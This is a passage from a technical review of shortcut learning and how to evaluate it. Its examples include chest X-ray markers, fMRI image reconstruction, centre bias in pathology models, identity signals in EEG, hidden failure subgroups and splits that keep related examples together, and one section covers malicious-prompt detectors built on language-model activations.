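The drop remained when DeGrave and colleagues relabelled the Valencia images, counting a case as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They did this to test whether the drop occurred because the disease was harder to see in those images. Images in scientific articles probably show unusually clear signs of disease, whereas many patients in Valencia had a positive laboratory test and perhaps no visible signs. The drop also remained when they used simpler models.

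They then tested a suspected shortcut directly. Heatmaps had highlighted the left/right body markers, whose style differed between the collections. When the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly smaller effects. This is strong evidence that the networks used the markers, although it comes from a single pair of images.

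Even the performance that remained on the Valencia data may have depended partly on shortcuts. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. If infected patients in both are more often men, a network can score better on both by recognising men. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that external validation alone may fail to detect a model that relies on shortcuts.

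### Smaller drops in recent radiology studies

More recent studies have often reported milder losses. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed six studies, published since 2022, that tested diagnostic models for CT and MRI scans both internally and externally. The median fall in AUC was about 0.03. The largest loss occurred in a model that detects neck fractures. In a group of older patients, its specificity (the share of people without a fracture whom it correctly clears) fell from 94% to 70%, while its sensitivity (the share of fractures it detects) stayed at about 85%.

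Only four of the six studies reported AUCs, so the median depends on very few models. One of these models detects multiple sclerosis lesions, and the review counts a version trained with added synthetic lesions, which had an external AUC of 0.933, compared with 0.836 without them. The review concludes that specificity falls most, but its table shows specificity rising in two studies.

An earlier review that Suleman and colleagues cite covered 86 algorithms. On external data, 81% of them did worse, and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 in AUC. The newer studies may reflect real progress, since several trained their models on data from many hospitals, but they may also be unrepresentative. Suleman and colleagues screened 318 records and excluded 211 because they lacked external validation, so how those models would have performed on external data is unknown.

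### Pictures reconstructed from brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Some recent systems use it to reconstruct the picture a person is looking at. A regression model translates the brain activity into numerical features of the picture, and an image generator turns those features into a new picture. Two such systems, StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser, gave impressive results on the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), a large collection of recordings from eight people looking at photographs.

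Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, tried both systems on another dataset, Deeprecon, whose training and test images come from different categories. They retrained the systems on Deeprecon's training images, so they were testing whether the method works on new data, not whether an already trained model does. The reconstructions still looked realistic but resembled the original pictures much less. Even when the person had seen a simple geometric shape, the systems produced a realistic image that looked little like it. An older method, iCNN, gave faithful reconstructions on both datasets.

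A shortage of data might explain part of the failure, since Deeprecon has only 1,200 natural training images, compared with 8,859 for one person in the NSD analysis. But iCNN still worked with the same number of images, and further tests on NSD suggest a different cause. Shirakawa and colleagues found that NSD's tens of thousands of photographs form only about 40 clusters, each of which a single word such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis" can describe. The test images come from the same clusters, and many closely match a training image in subject and layout. A system could therefore do well by recognising the cluster and generating a typical picture of it.

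Shirakawa and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first compared the features predicted from each brain recording with the true features of the test image and all 8,859 training images. If the system had captured the particular picture, the test image should usually have been the closest match. The test image was almost never the closest match on the features that guide the newer systems' image generators, while matching with iCNN's features was moderately successful.

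They then removed whole clusters from training. For example, they tested the regression model on pictures of skiing after training it on everything except skiing. Its accuracy at identifying the correct cluster was often 0%, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Accuracy was much higher with a training set of the same size that included the cluster.

The mathematics of the regression explains why the predictions stay near the training clusters. For a new brain recording, the predicted features are

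ŷ = Σ mᵢ yᵢ, summed over all training images i,

where yᵢ contains the features of training image i and the weight mᵢ depends on the brain activity. Every prediction is therefore a weighted sum of training examples. If those examples form 40 tight clusters, the predictions can vary in only about 40 directions, however many features there are. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. In their simulations, predictions for new clusters improved when the training data contained more clusters, so the problem is not inherent in linear regression.

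Researchers often score these systems by checking whether the predicted features are closer to the correct image than to another test image. This conceals the failure because a wrong prediction can still pass. For example, a prediction that resembles surfing is wrong for a picture of a skier, but it is closer to the skier than to a giraffe. As a result, the score frequently stayed above chance for clusters that the model had never seen.

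The choice of which pictures to show can also be misleading. For StableDiffusionReconstruction, researchers had generated five pictures for each test image and presented the one most similar to the original. Shirakawa and colleagues followed the same procedure with shuffled brain data, which had no link to the images, and still got convincing pictures. They also gave the generators the true features of the test images, as if the brain decoding had been perfect. The results had the right subject but did not look much like the originals, so better decoding alone would not make the reconstructions accurate.

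A newer dataset makes it easier to test models on images unlike NSD's photographs. In *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*, Gifford, Cichy and colleagues (2025) scanned NSD's eight participants while they looked at 284 controlled images, including noise patterns, gratings and single words. The team tested encoding models, which predict brain activity from an image, the reverse of reconstruction. Models trained on NSD predicted responses to the new images less well than responses to held-out NSD photographs.

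Noisier recordings could have caused the same drop, so Gifford and colleagues divided each score by the highest score that the noise would allow. The drop remained. On the new images, networks trained without labels also predicted brain activity better than networks trained to classify images, a difference that tests on NSD could not detect. This supports the use of more varied test images, but the study did not test whether any system can reconstruct them.

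### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A single outside source may be unusually easy or hard, but a leave-one-source-out test gives a result for every source. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied this test to classifiers that detect malicious prompts, which are inputs meant to make a language model misbehave. Fomin combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. The classifiers were simple linear models whose inputs were a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt.

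In ordinary cross-validation, every dataset contributes to both training and testing. For the leave-one-dataset-out test, Fomin merged two similar datasets and trained 17 classifiers, each without one dataset. The AUCs were:

| Language model supplying the activations | Cross-validation | Tested on datasets left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
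| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points, although the rounded figures for the smallest model imply 16.9. Llama's AUC was 0.997 on the datasets' official test sets, which are also in-distribution.

Classifiers can use a prompt's dataset as a shortcut, because six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. By the formula in the two-hospital example, a predictor that used only a prompt's dataset would have an AUC of about 0.97. A classifier trained to identify the dataset from the activations was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. However, single-class datasets do not explain the whole gap, because accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 points in five datasets with a more even mix of malicious and harmless prompts.

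Part of the fall in AUC may come from the way Fomin calculated it. AUC can't be calculated for a dataset with only one class, so Fomin pooled the predictions of all 17 classifiers. The pooled figure compares scores from different classifiers, which may not be on the same scale. The best threshold for separating malicious from harmless prompts ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. In each of the six datasets with both classes, a single classifier produced all the scores, and the AUCs for Llama ranged from 0.655 to 0.994. An average hides the sources on which the classifier does poorly. The results also depend on the language model. The classifier detected 98.9% of the prompts in one malicious dataset when it used Llama's activations and none when it used those of the smaller Qwen model.

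### Which features depend on one dataset

Training a classifier without each dataset in turn also shows which features depend on a particular dataset. Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's activations as a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Let w_j be the weight of feature j when the classifier trains on all datasets, and w_j^(−i) its weight when dataset i is left out. The feature's retention is

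r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j.

If a feature's weight is 2.0 with all the data, 1.9 without dataset A and 0.06 without dataset B, its retention is 0.03, and the feature gets nearly all of its weight from dataset B. A negative retention means that the feature switches from indicating one class to indicating the other when a dataset is removed.

Fomin classed features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. These made up 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama and 44% for Gemma. The cut-off is arbitrary, and raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the share for Llama from 14% to 56%. Low retention also suggests a shortcut but doesn't prove one, because a feature that correctly detects a kind of attack found in only one dataset will lose its weight when that dataset is left out.

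Removing the 14 shortcut features found for Llama changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried similar information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these features cause the gap.

Seven standard remedies did not close the gap either. They included giving more weight to small datasets, balancing the classes, and training the classifier to ignore which dataset a prompt came from. Their effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. The largest loss came from deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect, which suggests that some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps detect malicious prompts. Fomin did not try every setting, so one of these remedies might still work with different settings.

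A dataset left out of training may also closely resemble one that was kept. When Fomin left out single datasets, accuracy on the two datasets of directly harmful requests was 71.1%. With one left out, the classifier could still learn from the other, which was very similar. When Fomin left out whole categories of prompts, which removed both datasets from training, accuracy on them fell to 44.6%.

### Outside datasets with the same shortcut

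*Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) tests how well outside datasets reveal shortcuts in question answering, where a model must find the answer to a question in a given passage. Many popular models for this task were trained on a dataset called SQuAD, and researchers often use other question-answering datasets to check how well these models generalise.

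Štefánik and colleagues ranked a set of SQuAD-trained models by accuracy on five outside datasets, and again by how little they relied on five known shortcuts, such as picking a phrase close to words from the question. They measured reliance with a method from *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2024), which splits the test questions by whether a shortcut answers them correctly and compares a model's accuracy on the two groups. If accuracy is 90% on the questions the shortcut answers correctly and 81% on the rest, the relative drop is 10%.

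They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The ranking from the ordinary SQuAD test had a τ of 0.70 with the shortcut ranking, so the two agreed on about 85% of pairs. The rankings from three outside datasets agreed with it slightly more: NewsQA (0.75), AdversarialQA (0.76) and TriviaQA (0.81, or 0.87 elsewhere in the paper). But SearchQA had a τ of 0.25 and NaturalQuestions only 0.09, which is little better than ordering the models at random. Someone choosing the most robust model by its score on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could pick one that relied on shortcuts 23% more than the best choice.

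One reason is that the datasets share shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues trained the same kind of model on each outside dataset, and most of these models relied on SQuAD's shortcuts at least as much as a SQuAD-trained model did. The average relative drop was about 3% after training on SQuAD, 15% after TriviaQA and 16% after SearchQA. Mikula and colleagues had also found that models trained on outside datasets depended on such shortcuts about as much as the original model.

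Shared shortcuts cannot be the whole explanation, because training on TriviaQA strongly encouraged them and TriviaQA was still the best dataset for detecting them. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the unusual formatting of SearchQA and NaturalQuestions distorts the rankings. Their measure covers only known shortcuts, and questions that a shortcut cannot answer may be harder for other reasons.

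A good score on outside data is therefore most informative when researchers have checked that the suspected shortcut fails there. They can divide the outside questions by whether the shortcut gives the right answer, as Mikula and colleagues did with SQuAD. They can also train a model to predict the suspected attribute, such as a patient's sex, and see whether the predicted attribute is linked to the label at the new source. If it is, they need another source where the link is absent or reversed.

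### Other reasons for a lower score

A drop on outside data can also mislead, because several things besides a lost shortcut can cause it. The most common is a different rate of disease. In Zech and colleagues' study, at thresholds that caught at least 95% of cases, 27.9% of the patients whom the pooled network flagged at NIH and Mount Sinai had pneumonia, compared with 1.3% in Indiana. Pneumonia was about ten times rarer in Indiana. Even if the network had cleared healthy patients just as reliably there, the share of flagged patients with pneumonia would have fallen to about 3.2%, so the lower rate alone explains most of the drop.

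The AUC within a single hospital avoids this problem, since it doesn't depend directly on how common the disease is. Researchers can also resample the data so that every source has the same disease rate, as Zech and colleagues did. Neither method helps if the disease is also milder or harder to see at the new hospital.

To find out whether the new cases are harder, researchers can compare the model with one trained at the new source. The single-hospital networks in the same study allow this comparison:

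| Tested at | AUC of network trained there | AUC of network trained at the other hospital |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.717 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.695 |

The Mount Sinai network's score fell by 0.085, from 0.802 on its own hospital's data to 0.717 on NIH data. The network trained at NIH scored only 0.750 on the same data, so the Mount Sinai network was just 0.033 below it. The rest of the drop suggests that the NIH test was harder or that its labels were less accurate. In the other direction, the NIH network's score fell by only 0.055, about half of the 0.107 by which it trailed the network trained at Mount Sinai.

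A local network is an imperfect standard because it may also use shortcuts. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. A network trained elsewhere may therefore do worse than the local one because it lacks a local shortcut, rather than because it has lost a shortcut that worked where it was trained.

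The pattern of errors can help show why accuracy fell. If a network relies on the style of a marker, it should give too many false alarms for healthy patients whose X-rays carry the style it associates with disease, and miss too many ill patients whose X-rays carry the other style. Harder cases or noisier labels would lower accuracy for both styles. If researchers can edit the images, they can also test for this reliance by swapping the markers, which leaves the patients, the disease rate and the labels unchanged.

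## Subgroups and source fingerprints inside a dataset

Researchers often have no outside data, but their dataset records where each example came from or other facts about the patient. With these records, they can hold a suspected confounder fixed, or measure how strongly a model's internal representation of an image reflects where the image came from. If they can leave one source out of training, they can also search it for groups of examples on which the usual ranking of models does not hold.

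### Holding the confounder fixed

A stratified evaluation groups the test examples by the suspected confounder and measures performance within each group, for example by computing the AUC within each hospital. It also works for confounders that are part of the disease itself, which testing on data from another hospital may not expose.

In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict biomarkers from microscope images of tumours. These biomarkers are molecular traits, such as mutations, that help doctors choose a treatment. Laboratories normally test for them directly, but predicting them from an image would be faster and cheaper. They analysed more than 8,000 patient samples of breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancer, according to the University of Warwick's *AI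 cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*.

Many biomarkers occur together. For example, mutations in the gene BRAF often accompany microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in repetitive stretches of DNA, so a model can predict BRAF mutations by detecting MSI. Suppose 200 of 1,000 tumours have MSI, and the BRAF mutation occurs in 100 of these and in 40 of the other 800. A model that detects only MSI has an AUC of 0.80 for BRAF, by the formula used for the two hospitals, but its AUC is 0.5 within the group with MSI and within the group without it.

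In the real data, accuracy fell substantially when the researchers tested models within a single subgroup, such as tumours with MSI or high-grade breast cancers, whose cells look very abnormal. The link between BRAF and MSI exists outside the dataset, unlike a link between pneumonia and a particular hospital, and may well hold at other hospitals. A model that relies on it could therefore pass external validation and still fail for patients who have only one of the two traits.

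The confounder alone can also serve as a baseline. For some biomarkers, the deep-learning models were just over 80% accurate, while tumour grade alone gave about 75%. Pathologists already assess grade, so the models added little. This comparison doesn't show that the models use grade, because two predictors can reach similar accuracy with different information. The lower accuracy within strata is better evidence that they do. Dawood and colleagues conclude that such models cannot yet replace molecular tests but could help decide which patients to test first.

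Accuracy can also fall within a stratum because its cases are harder or because stratifying removes legitimate information. For instance, if a mutation makes tumours grow abnormally, high grade is one of its real effects, and comparing only high-grade tumours hides that effect.

Small strata are a more practical problem. With 8,000 samples across four cancers, each cancer has about 2,000. Five yes-or-no confounders would divide each cancer's patients into 32 strata of about 62, and a mutation found in 10% of patients would appear about six times in each stratum. Even in a larger stratum, with 10 positive and 100 negative cases, a measured AUC of 0.70 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.51 to 0.89, so researchers can hold only a few confounders fixed at once.

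### Counting neighbours in pathology models

Many pathology systems now start from a foundation model, an encoder pretrained on a large collection of images, usually without labels. Researchers then train small classifiers on the representation (a list of numbers) it produces for each image. Medical centres stain and scan tissue differently, which can give images from the same centre similar representations. If it does, a classifier can easily learn to recognise the centre.

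To measure this risk, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced the robustness index. For each image, they found the 50 images with the most similar representations. The index is the number of these neighbours that show the same type of cancer divided by the number that come from the same centre, both summed over all images. A value above 1 means that cancer type influences similarity more than the centre does.

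A neighbour that shares both the cancer and the centre adds to both counts, although it doesn't show which of the two made the images similar. A later benchmark, PathoROB, therefore uses a different index. It counts only S, the neighbours with the same biological class from another centre, and O, the neighbours of another class from the same centre:

robustness index = S / (S + O), with S and O each summed over all images.

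This index runs from 0 to 1. The following example compares two models by the ten nearest neighbours of one image:

| Neighbours of the image | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Same cancer, same centre | 4 | 4 |
| Same cancer, other centre | 2 | 5 |
| Other cancer, same centre | 3 | 1 |
| Other cancer, other centre | 1 | 0 |
| Original index | 6/7 = 0.86 | 9/5 = 1.80 |
| PathoROB index | 2/5 = 0.40 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

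De Jong and colleagues tested ten models on 2,000 small image patches of five cancers from five centres. Only Virchow2 had an index above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than its predecessor Phikon at 0.84. A simple classifier could identify the centre from Phikon-v2's representations 99.3% of the time, but the type of cancer only 83%.

The centre that supplied an image also contributed to errors. De Jong and colleagues used a classifier that gives each patch the most common label among its nearest neighbours, and examined the neighbours responsible for its mistakes. This analysis covered only breast and colon cancer, for which all five centres had supplied images. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest of these neighbours came from the same centre as the misclassified patch, compared with the roughly one-fifth expected if the centre had no influence.

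In *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), Kömen, de Jong and colleagues introduced the PathoROB benchmark and found weaknesses in all 20 models they tested. PathoROB draws on three image collections and covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), summarising an earlier version of the results, reports scores from 0.463 to 0.877 on PathoROB's robustness index. Models trained on more data tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.69. Analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* describes a model that classified a clearly malignant sample as healthy because the hospital it came from had supplied almost only healthy samples.

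Standardising the colours and statistically correcting the representations for differences between centres reduced such errors but did not eliminate them. Further training can raise the index. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports increases of 0.048 to 0.366 for every model tested, with scores converging towards 0.9. The models' ability to separate biological classes changed comparatively little.

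### Images that the average hides

A single index for a model can hide the images on which the centre matters most, and may also leave out many images. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, examined the PathoROB index on Camelyon, a collection of tumour and normal tissue images from several centres. Only 10% to 46% of the images contributed to a model's score. The index used each image's 11 nearest neighbours, and for most images, every neighbour shared either both class and centre with the image or neither. The first informative neighbour, one that shared only class or only centre, typically ranked about 149th out of 20,400.

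Grisi and colleagues therefore proposed a margin that exists for every image:

margin = (d_centre − d_class) / (d_centre + d_class).

Here d_class is the average distance to the five nearest images of the same class from other centres, and d_centre is the average distance to the five nearest images of another class from the same centre. If d_class is 0.2 and d_centre is 0.3, the margin is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A negative margin means that images from the same centre are closer together than images of the same class.

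All 20 pathology models had images with negative margins. Virchow2 and CONCH had the highest median margin on Camelyon, 0.20, but the margin was zero or negative for 12.9% of images with Virchow2 and 22.5% with CONCH. With Hibou-L, the weakest model, it was zero or negative for 99.3% of images. DINOv2-B, a general image model included as a control, had a higher median margin than 11 of the pathology models, although it was worse than all of them at separating tumour from normal tissue.

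For ranking whole models, the margin adds little to a simpler test of how accurately a nearest-neighbour classifier can identify the centre. Models with higher accuracy on that test had lower median margins, with a rank correlation of −0.94. The margin's advantage is that it can be used to identify individual images, but Grisi and colleagues used it only to compare models and have not yet shown that it can diagnose failures within one model.

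### Whether a model uses the source it encodes

A classifier may encode the source of its data without relying on it. The photoacoustic classifiers trained on balanced data, for example, encoded the device but did not rely on it. To test the connection between encoding and reliance, Grisi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on each model's representations while gradually strengthening the association between centre and class in the training data. Models with higher median margins lost less accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.93 at centres represented in training and 0.64 to 0.85 at new centres, where other differences also affect accuracy.

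The representation therefore indicates how vulnerable a classifier will be if its training data link the centre to the label, but it may do little harm without that link. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology* tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours under controlled changes of stain and scanner. Several were encouragingly robust, especially when training included a few slides with varied stains. One of the robust models was Virchow, although Grisi and colleagues could identify the centre from its representations about 94% of the time.

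Encoding a source also says little about what pretraining taught a model. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, trained classifiers to identify which of six sites had made a brain MRI scan, using 546 people's scans. Scores run from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect accuracy. These are the results from the models' last stage and from the scan itself:

| Input to the site classifier | Score for identifying the site |
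|---|---|
| Model pretrained on brain MRI | 0.948 |
| Model pretrained on CT scans | 0.926 |
| Same network with random weights | 0.956 |
| Scan shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 points, no model | 0.95 |

The best score for age, sex or autism diagnosis, at any stage of any of the three models, was 0.41. The two controls in the last rows of the table show that the site signal is already plain in the scans. Without them, a reader might conclude that pretraining had taught the models to recognise sites. Rahbar recommends running both controls in every study of this kind.

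The sites had also scanned different people. Adjusting for age, sex and diagnosis lowered the site score by no more than 5%, so these traits explain little of it. Unrecorded traits, such as head movement, could still contribute.

Rahbar's results also show why researchers should repeat such comparisons on many random splits. On one split, a pretrained model beat the untrained one by at least 0.05 in 5 of 30 comparisons on age, sex and diagnosis. When the results were averaged over 50 splits, only one of the 30 comparisons showed a lead that large.

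### Erasing a person's identity from EEG

Researchers can test whether a source signal interferes with a task by removing it from the representation and measuring performance again. Lin, Wu and Jung (2026), in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, did this for the identity of the person in an EEG recording. Identity can mislead a classifier even if nobody appears in both the training and test data, because in a small study some stable trait of the brain or skull may happen to be more common among the ill participants than the healthy ones.

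Lin and colleagues tested three foundation models on four EEG datasets with 17 to 65 people each. A linear classifier trained on a model's representations identified the person from five seconds of EEG 59% to 99.5% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. The researchers then erased the directions in which different people's average representations differ. With 36 people, this removes 35 of the representation's 200 or 512 dimensions.

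Suppose a model describes each recording by two numbers. The first is 10 for person A and 20 for person B. The second is 1 when either person rests and 2 when either does mental arithmetic. Erasing the first number removes the person's identity and leaves the task information intact. But suppose the model is meant to detect dementia, which A has and B does not. Only the first number separates the two people, so erasing it also removes the information needed for the diagnosis, whether or not dementia caused the difference.

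One of the datasets did contain recordings of 36 people at rest and during mental arithmetic. The results there were:

| Model | Person identified before erasure | Person identified after erasure, nonlinear classifier | Change in accuracy on rest versus arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBraM | 79.6% | 1.6% | +12.0 points |
| CBraMod | 70.5% | 2.5% | +6.0 points |
| REVE | 99.5% | 3.3% | +7.4 points |

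Before identity information was erased, the three models were 71% to 76% accurate on the task, worse than a simple classifier that used standard measures of brain rhythms (84.7%). After erasure, LaBraM reached 87.5%, so identity information had been obscuring a real signal. Erasure also improved accuracy on three other datasets whose labels have an established EEG marker, but gave mixed or negative results on two whose labels have no such marker.

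The method guarantees only that linear classifiers can no longer identify the person. On a sleep-deprivation dataset, a nonlinear classifier still identified people from REVE's representations 56% of the time after erasure. For Alzheimer's disease, where each person has one fixed label, Lin and colleagues could not measure the effect on accuracy, for the reason given in the example. They recommend recording each person in both states when the condition changes over time, and seeking independent physiological evidence when it doesn't.

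Training the whole model on the task raised the share of variation in the representation that reflects which person was recorded by 10 to 63 percentage points in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The share that reflects the label rose consistently only on the two datasets whose label has an established EEG marker, by 0.6 to 8.4 points.

Pretraining may be partly responsible. *DEFT* (2026) reports that identity is easier to read from CBraMod's representations than from raw EEG features, and Lin and colleagues found that it becomes easier to read within the first few layers of all three models. But Rahbar's site scores rose from about 0.70 to 0.95 across the layers of a network with random weights. Testing an untrained copy of each EEG model would show how much of the increase comes from the network's design alone.

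### Searching for subgroups without labels

All these methods require a record of the suspected source or confounder. Researchers can also look for examples on which better models do worse, even without a record of what those examples have in common.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many models on data from inside and outside the training distribution. On most of the datasets they tried, accuracy inside the distribution had a close positive correlation with accuracy outside it. For example, models kept their ranking on the rebuilt ImageNet. The correlation was weaker on some data, including a version of Camelyon.

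Some researchers have taken this pattern as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare, since a model that gained its in-distribution accuracy from a shortcut should do worse elsewhere. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that averages can hide the harm. Suppose model A scores 90% on the in-distribution test and model B scores 80%. Of 100 new images, 70 resemble the training data and 30 do not. A is right on 66 of the 70 and 9 of the 30, while B is right on 50 and 15. A is more accurate overall, 75% to 65%, but on the 30 unusual images A scores 30% and B scores 50%.

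Their method, OODSelect, searches for such groups in four steps:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data and measure each one's in-distribution accuracy.
2. Record which of the new examples each model classifies correctly.
3. Choose a size for the group and give every new example a weight between 0 and 1. Adjust the weights to make the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the weighted examples as low as possible, with a penalty if the weights don't add up to the chosen size.
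4. Calculate the correlation again with models that played no part in choosing the group.

Salaudeen and colleagues looked for the largest group with a correlation below −0.3. They found one in every dataset, though the sizes varied widely:

| Dataset | New examples | Largest group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
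| Camelyon, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Everyday objects (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Drawings of objects (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The correlation was 0.86 across all the new chest X-rays but −0.60 on the selected 55,000. In Jarvis (2026), *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi puts the finding more strongly, saying that the best model on average could be the worst one for 6% to 75% of the new data. The 75% is the paper's rounded figure for chest X-rays. That can happen, but the figures rest on a weaker criterion, a correlation below −0.3, which means that better models tend to do worse on the group. The best model need not be the worst there.

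The correlation was near zero on the examples that models most often misclassified, so the groups are not simply the hardest examples. On random selections, it stayed strongly positive. The reversal also held, though less strongly, when the models used to choose the group differed in design from those used to check it.

Wrong labels could produce a similar reversal, because a better model is more likely to give the true answer, which then counts as an error. In a two-class task, if the correctly labeled images followed the usual pattern, more than half the group would need wrong labels to reverse the trend. For the chest X-rays, that would mean at least 27,500 wrong labels, or 38% of all the new images, so label errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Label errors are a more plausible explanation for the 250 drawings.

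Knowing which examples belong to a group doesn't explain why models fail on them. The chest X-ray data included patient records. In these, one category of pleural conditions (those affecting the lining of the lungs) appeared in 68% of the selected group, compared with 61% of all the new images. The group also differed in sex, race and the presence of medical devices. Most of the other datasets had no such records, and AI-generated descriptions were unreliable. The check in the fourth step uses new models but the same examples, so a hospital would need to know what defines the group before it could apply the result to its next patient.

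OODSelect also needs labelled examples from a second source, although one of the sources in a pooled dataset can serve if the models train without it. It can reveal the effect of an unrecorded confounder, but only if the confounder's link to the label breaks for some of the new examples. Suppose every hospital uses portable X-ray machines for its sickest patients and nobody records the type of machine. Researchers then cannot stratify by machine or test whether a representation encodes it. Because the type of machine helps predict illness at every hospital, better models may use this shortcut without doing worse on any large group.

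## Splitting related examples: patients, proteins and molecules

Random splits also fail when a dataset contains related examples, such as two photographs of the same eye, two proteins from one family, or two drug candidates that differ by a few atoms. Related examples usually have similar labels, so if one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a model can predict the test label by recognising the resemblance. A similarity-aware split, which keeps related examples in the same set, is easy to make if the dataset records the groups, but researchers often have to work them out from the examples themselves.

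### Several photographs of one patient

Vasilev, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images*, trained a network to detect 15 conditions in photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. They first divided their 20,351 images at random, so photographs of one patient could appear in both the training and test sets. They then grouped the images by patient, divided the groups, and tested three newly trained versions of the model:

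| Measure, averaged over conditions | Split by image | Split by patient |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.976 | 0.934 |
| Average precision | 0.976 | 0.642 |
| F1 | 0.931 | 0.623 |

The researchers identified related images by comparing the images themselves. They gave each image a 64-bit code that summarised its appearance and treated two images as near-duplicates if their codes differed in at most 8 bits. They also traced the blood vessels, whose pattern is unique to each eye. If at least 25 points in two vessel patterns lined up, they assigned both images to the same patient. A dense cataract can hide the vessels, so the researchers probably missed some matches, and a little leakage may remain.

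The AUC fell by 0.04 and average precision by 0.33, mainly because some of the conditions are rare. To calculate average precision, one goes down the list of images from the highest score to the lowest. At each true case, one notes what share of the images so far are true cases, and then averages these shares. If f false alarms come first and all n true cases follow, the result is

average precision = (1/n) Σ k/(f + k), summed over k from 1 to n.

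If 1% of the images without a condition rank above all the images with it, and the rest rank below them, the AUC is 0.99. For a common condition with 800 cases and 3,200 other images, 32 false alarms come first and the average precision is 0.87. For a rare condition with 20 cases and 4,000 other images, there are 40 false alarms and the average precision is only 0.20. When a condition is rare, a small loss in AUC can mean that most of the top-ranked images are false alarms.

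In the retinal study, five conditions had only 18 to 23 images each in the original test set, but each counted as much towards the average as a common condition. For three rare conditions (signs of atherosclerosis, high blood pressure and lupus), F1 fell from 0.90–0.94 to 0.32–0.42. Vasilev and colleagues say the AUC stayed stable because it doesn't depend on a threshold. Rarity is the better explanation, because average precision doesn't depend on a threshold either.

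Memorising patients may not explain the whole drop, because the models and test images also changed. The AUC for glaucoma rose from 0.979 to 0.995. The original average precision of 0.976 also looks unusually high, since the same model reached only 0.900 on its validation images. The drop from 0.900 would still be 0.26.

### How to build a similarity-aware split

The grouping of the retinal images is an example of a general method:

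1. Choose a measure of similarity that suits the task, such as the share of positions at which two protein sequences match.
2. Choose a threshold and link every pair of examples whose similarity exceeds it.
3. Find the connected components. Two examples belong to the same component if a path of links leads from one to the other.
4. Assign each component as a whole to either training or testing.

*Refnd* (Lavertu, Côté and colleagues, 2026) justifies this method by describing a dataset as a sample from many hidden family trees. Proteins descend from common ancestors, and chemists develop new drugs by modifying known molecules. If the links recover the trees correctly, every test example comes from a tree that is absent from training.

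The method can fail when intermediate proteins link different families. Suppose A, B and C are short proteins, each a chain of ten amino acids. B differs from A at three positions, and C differs from B at three other positions. A and B are then 70% identical, as are B and C, but A and C are only 40% identical. A threshold of 50% links A to B and B to C. If A goes to training and C to testing, B will be separated from a relative in either set. All three must therefore stay together, even though A and C could be separated if B did not exist.

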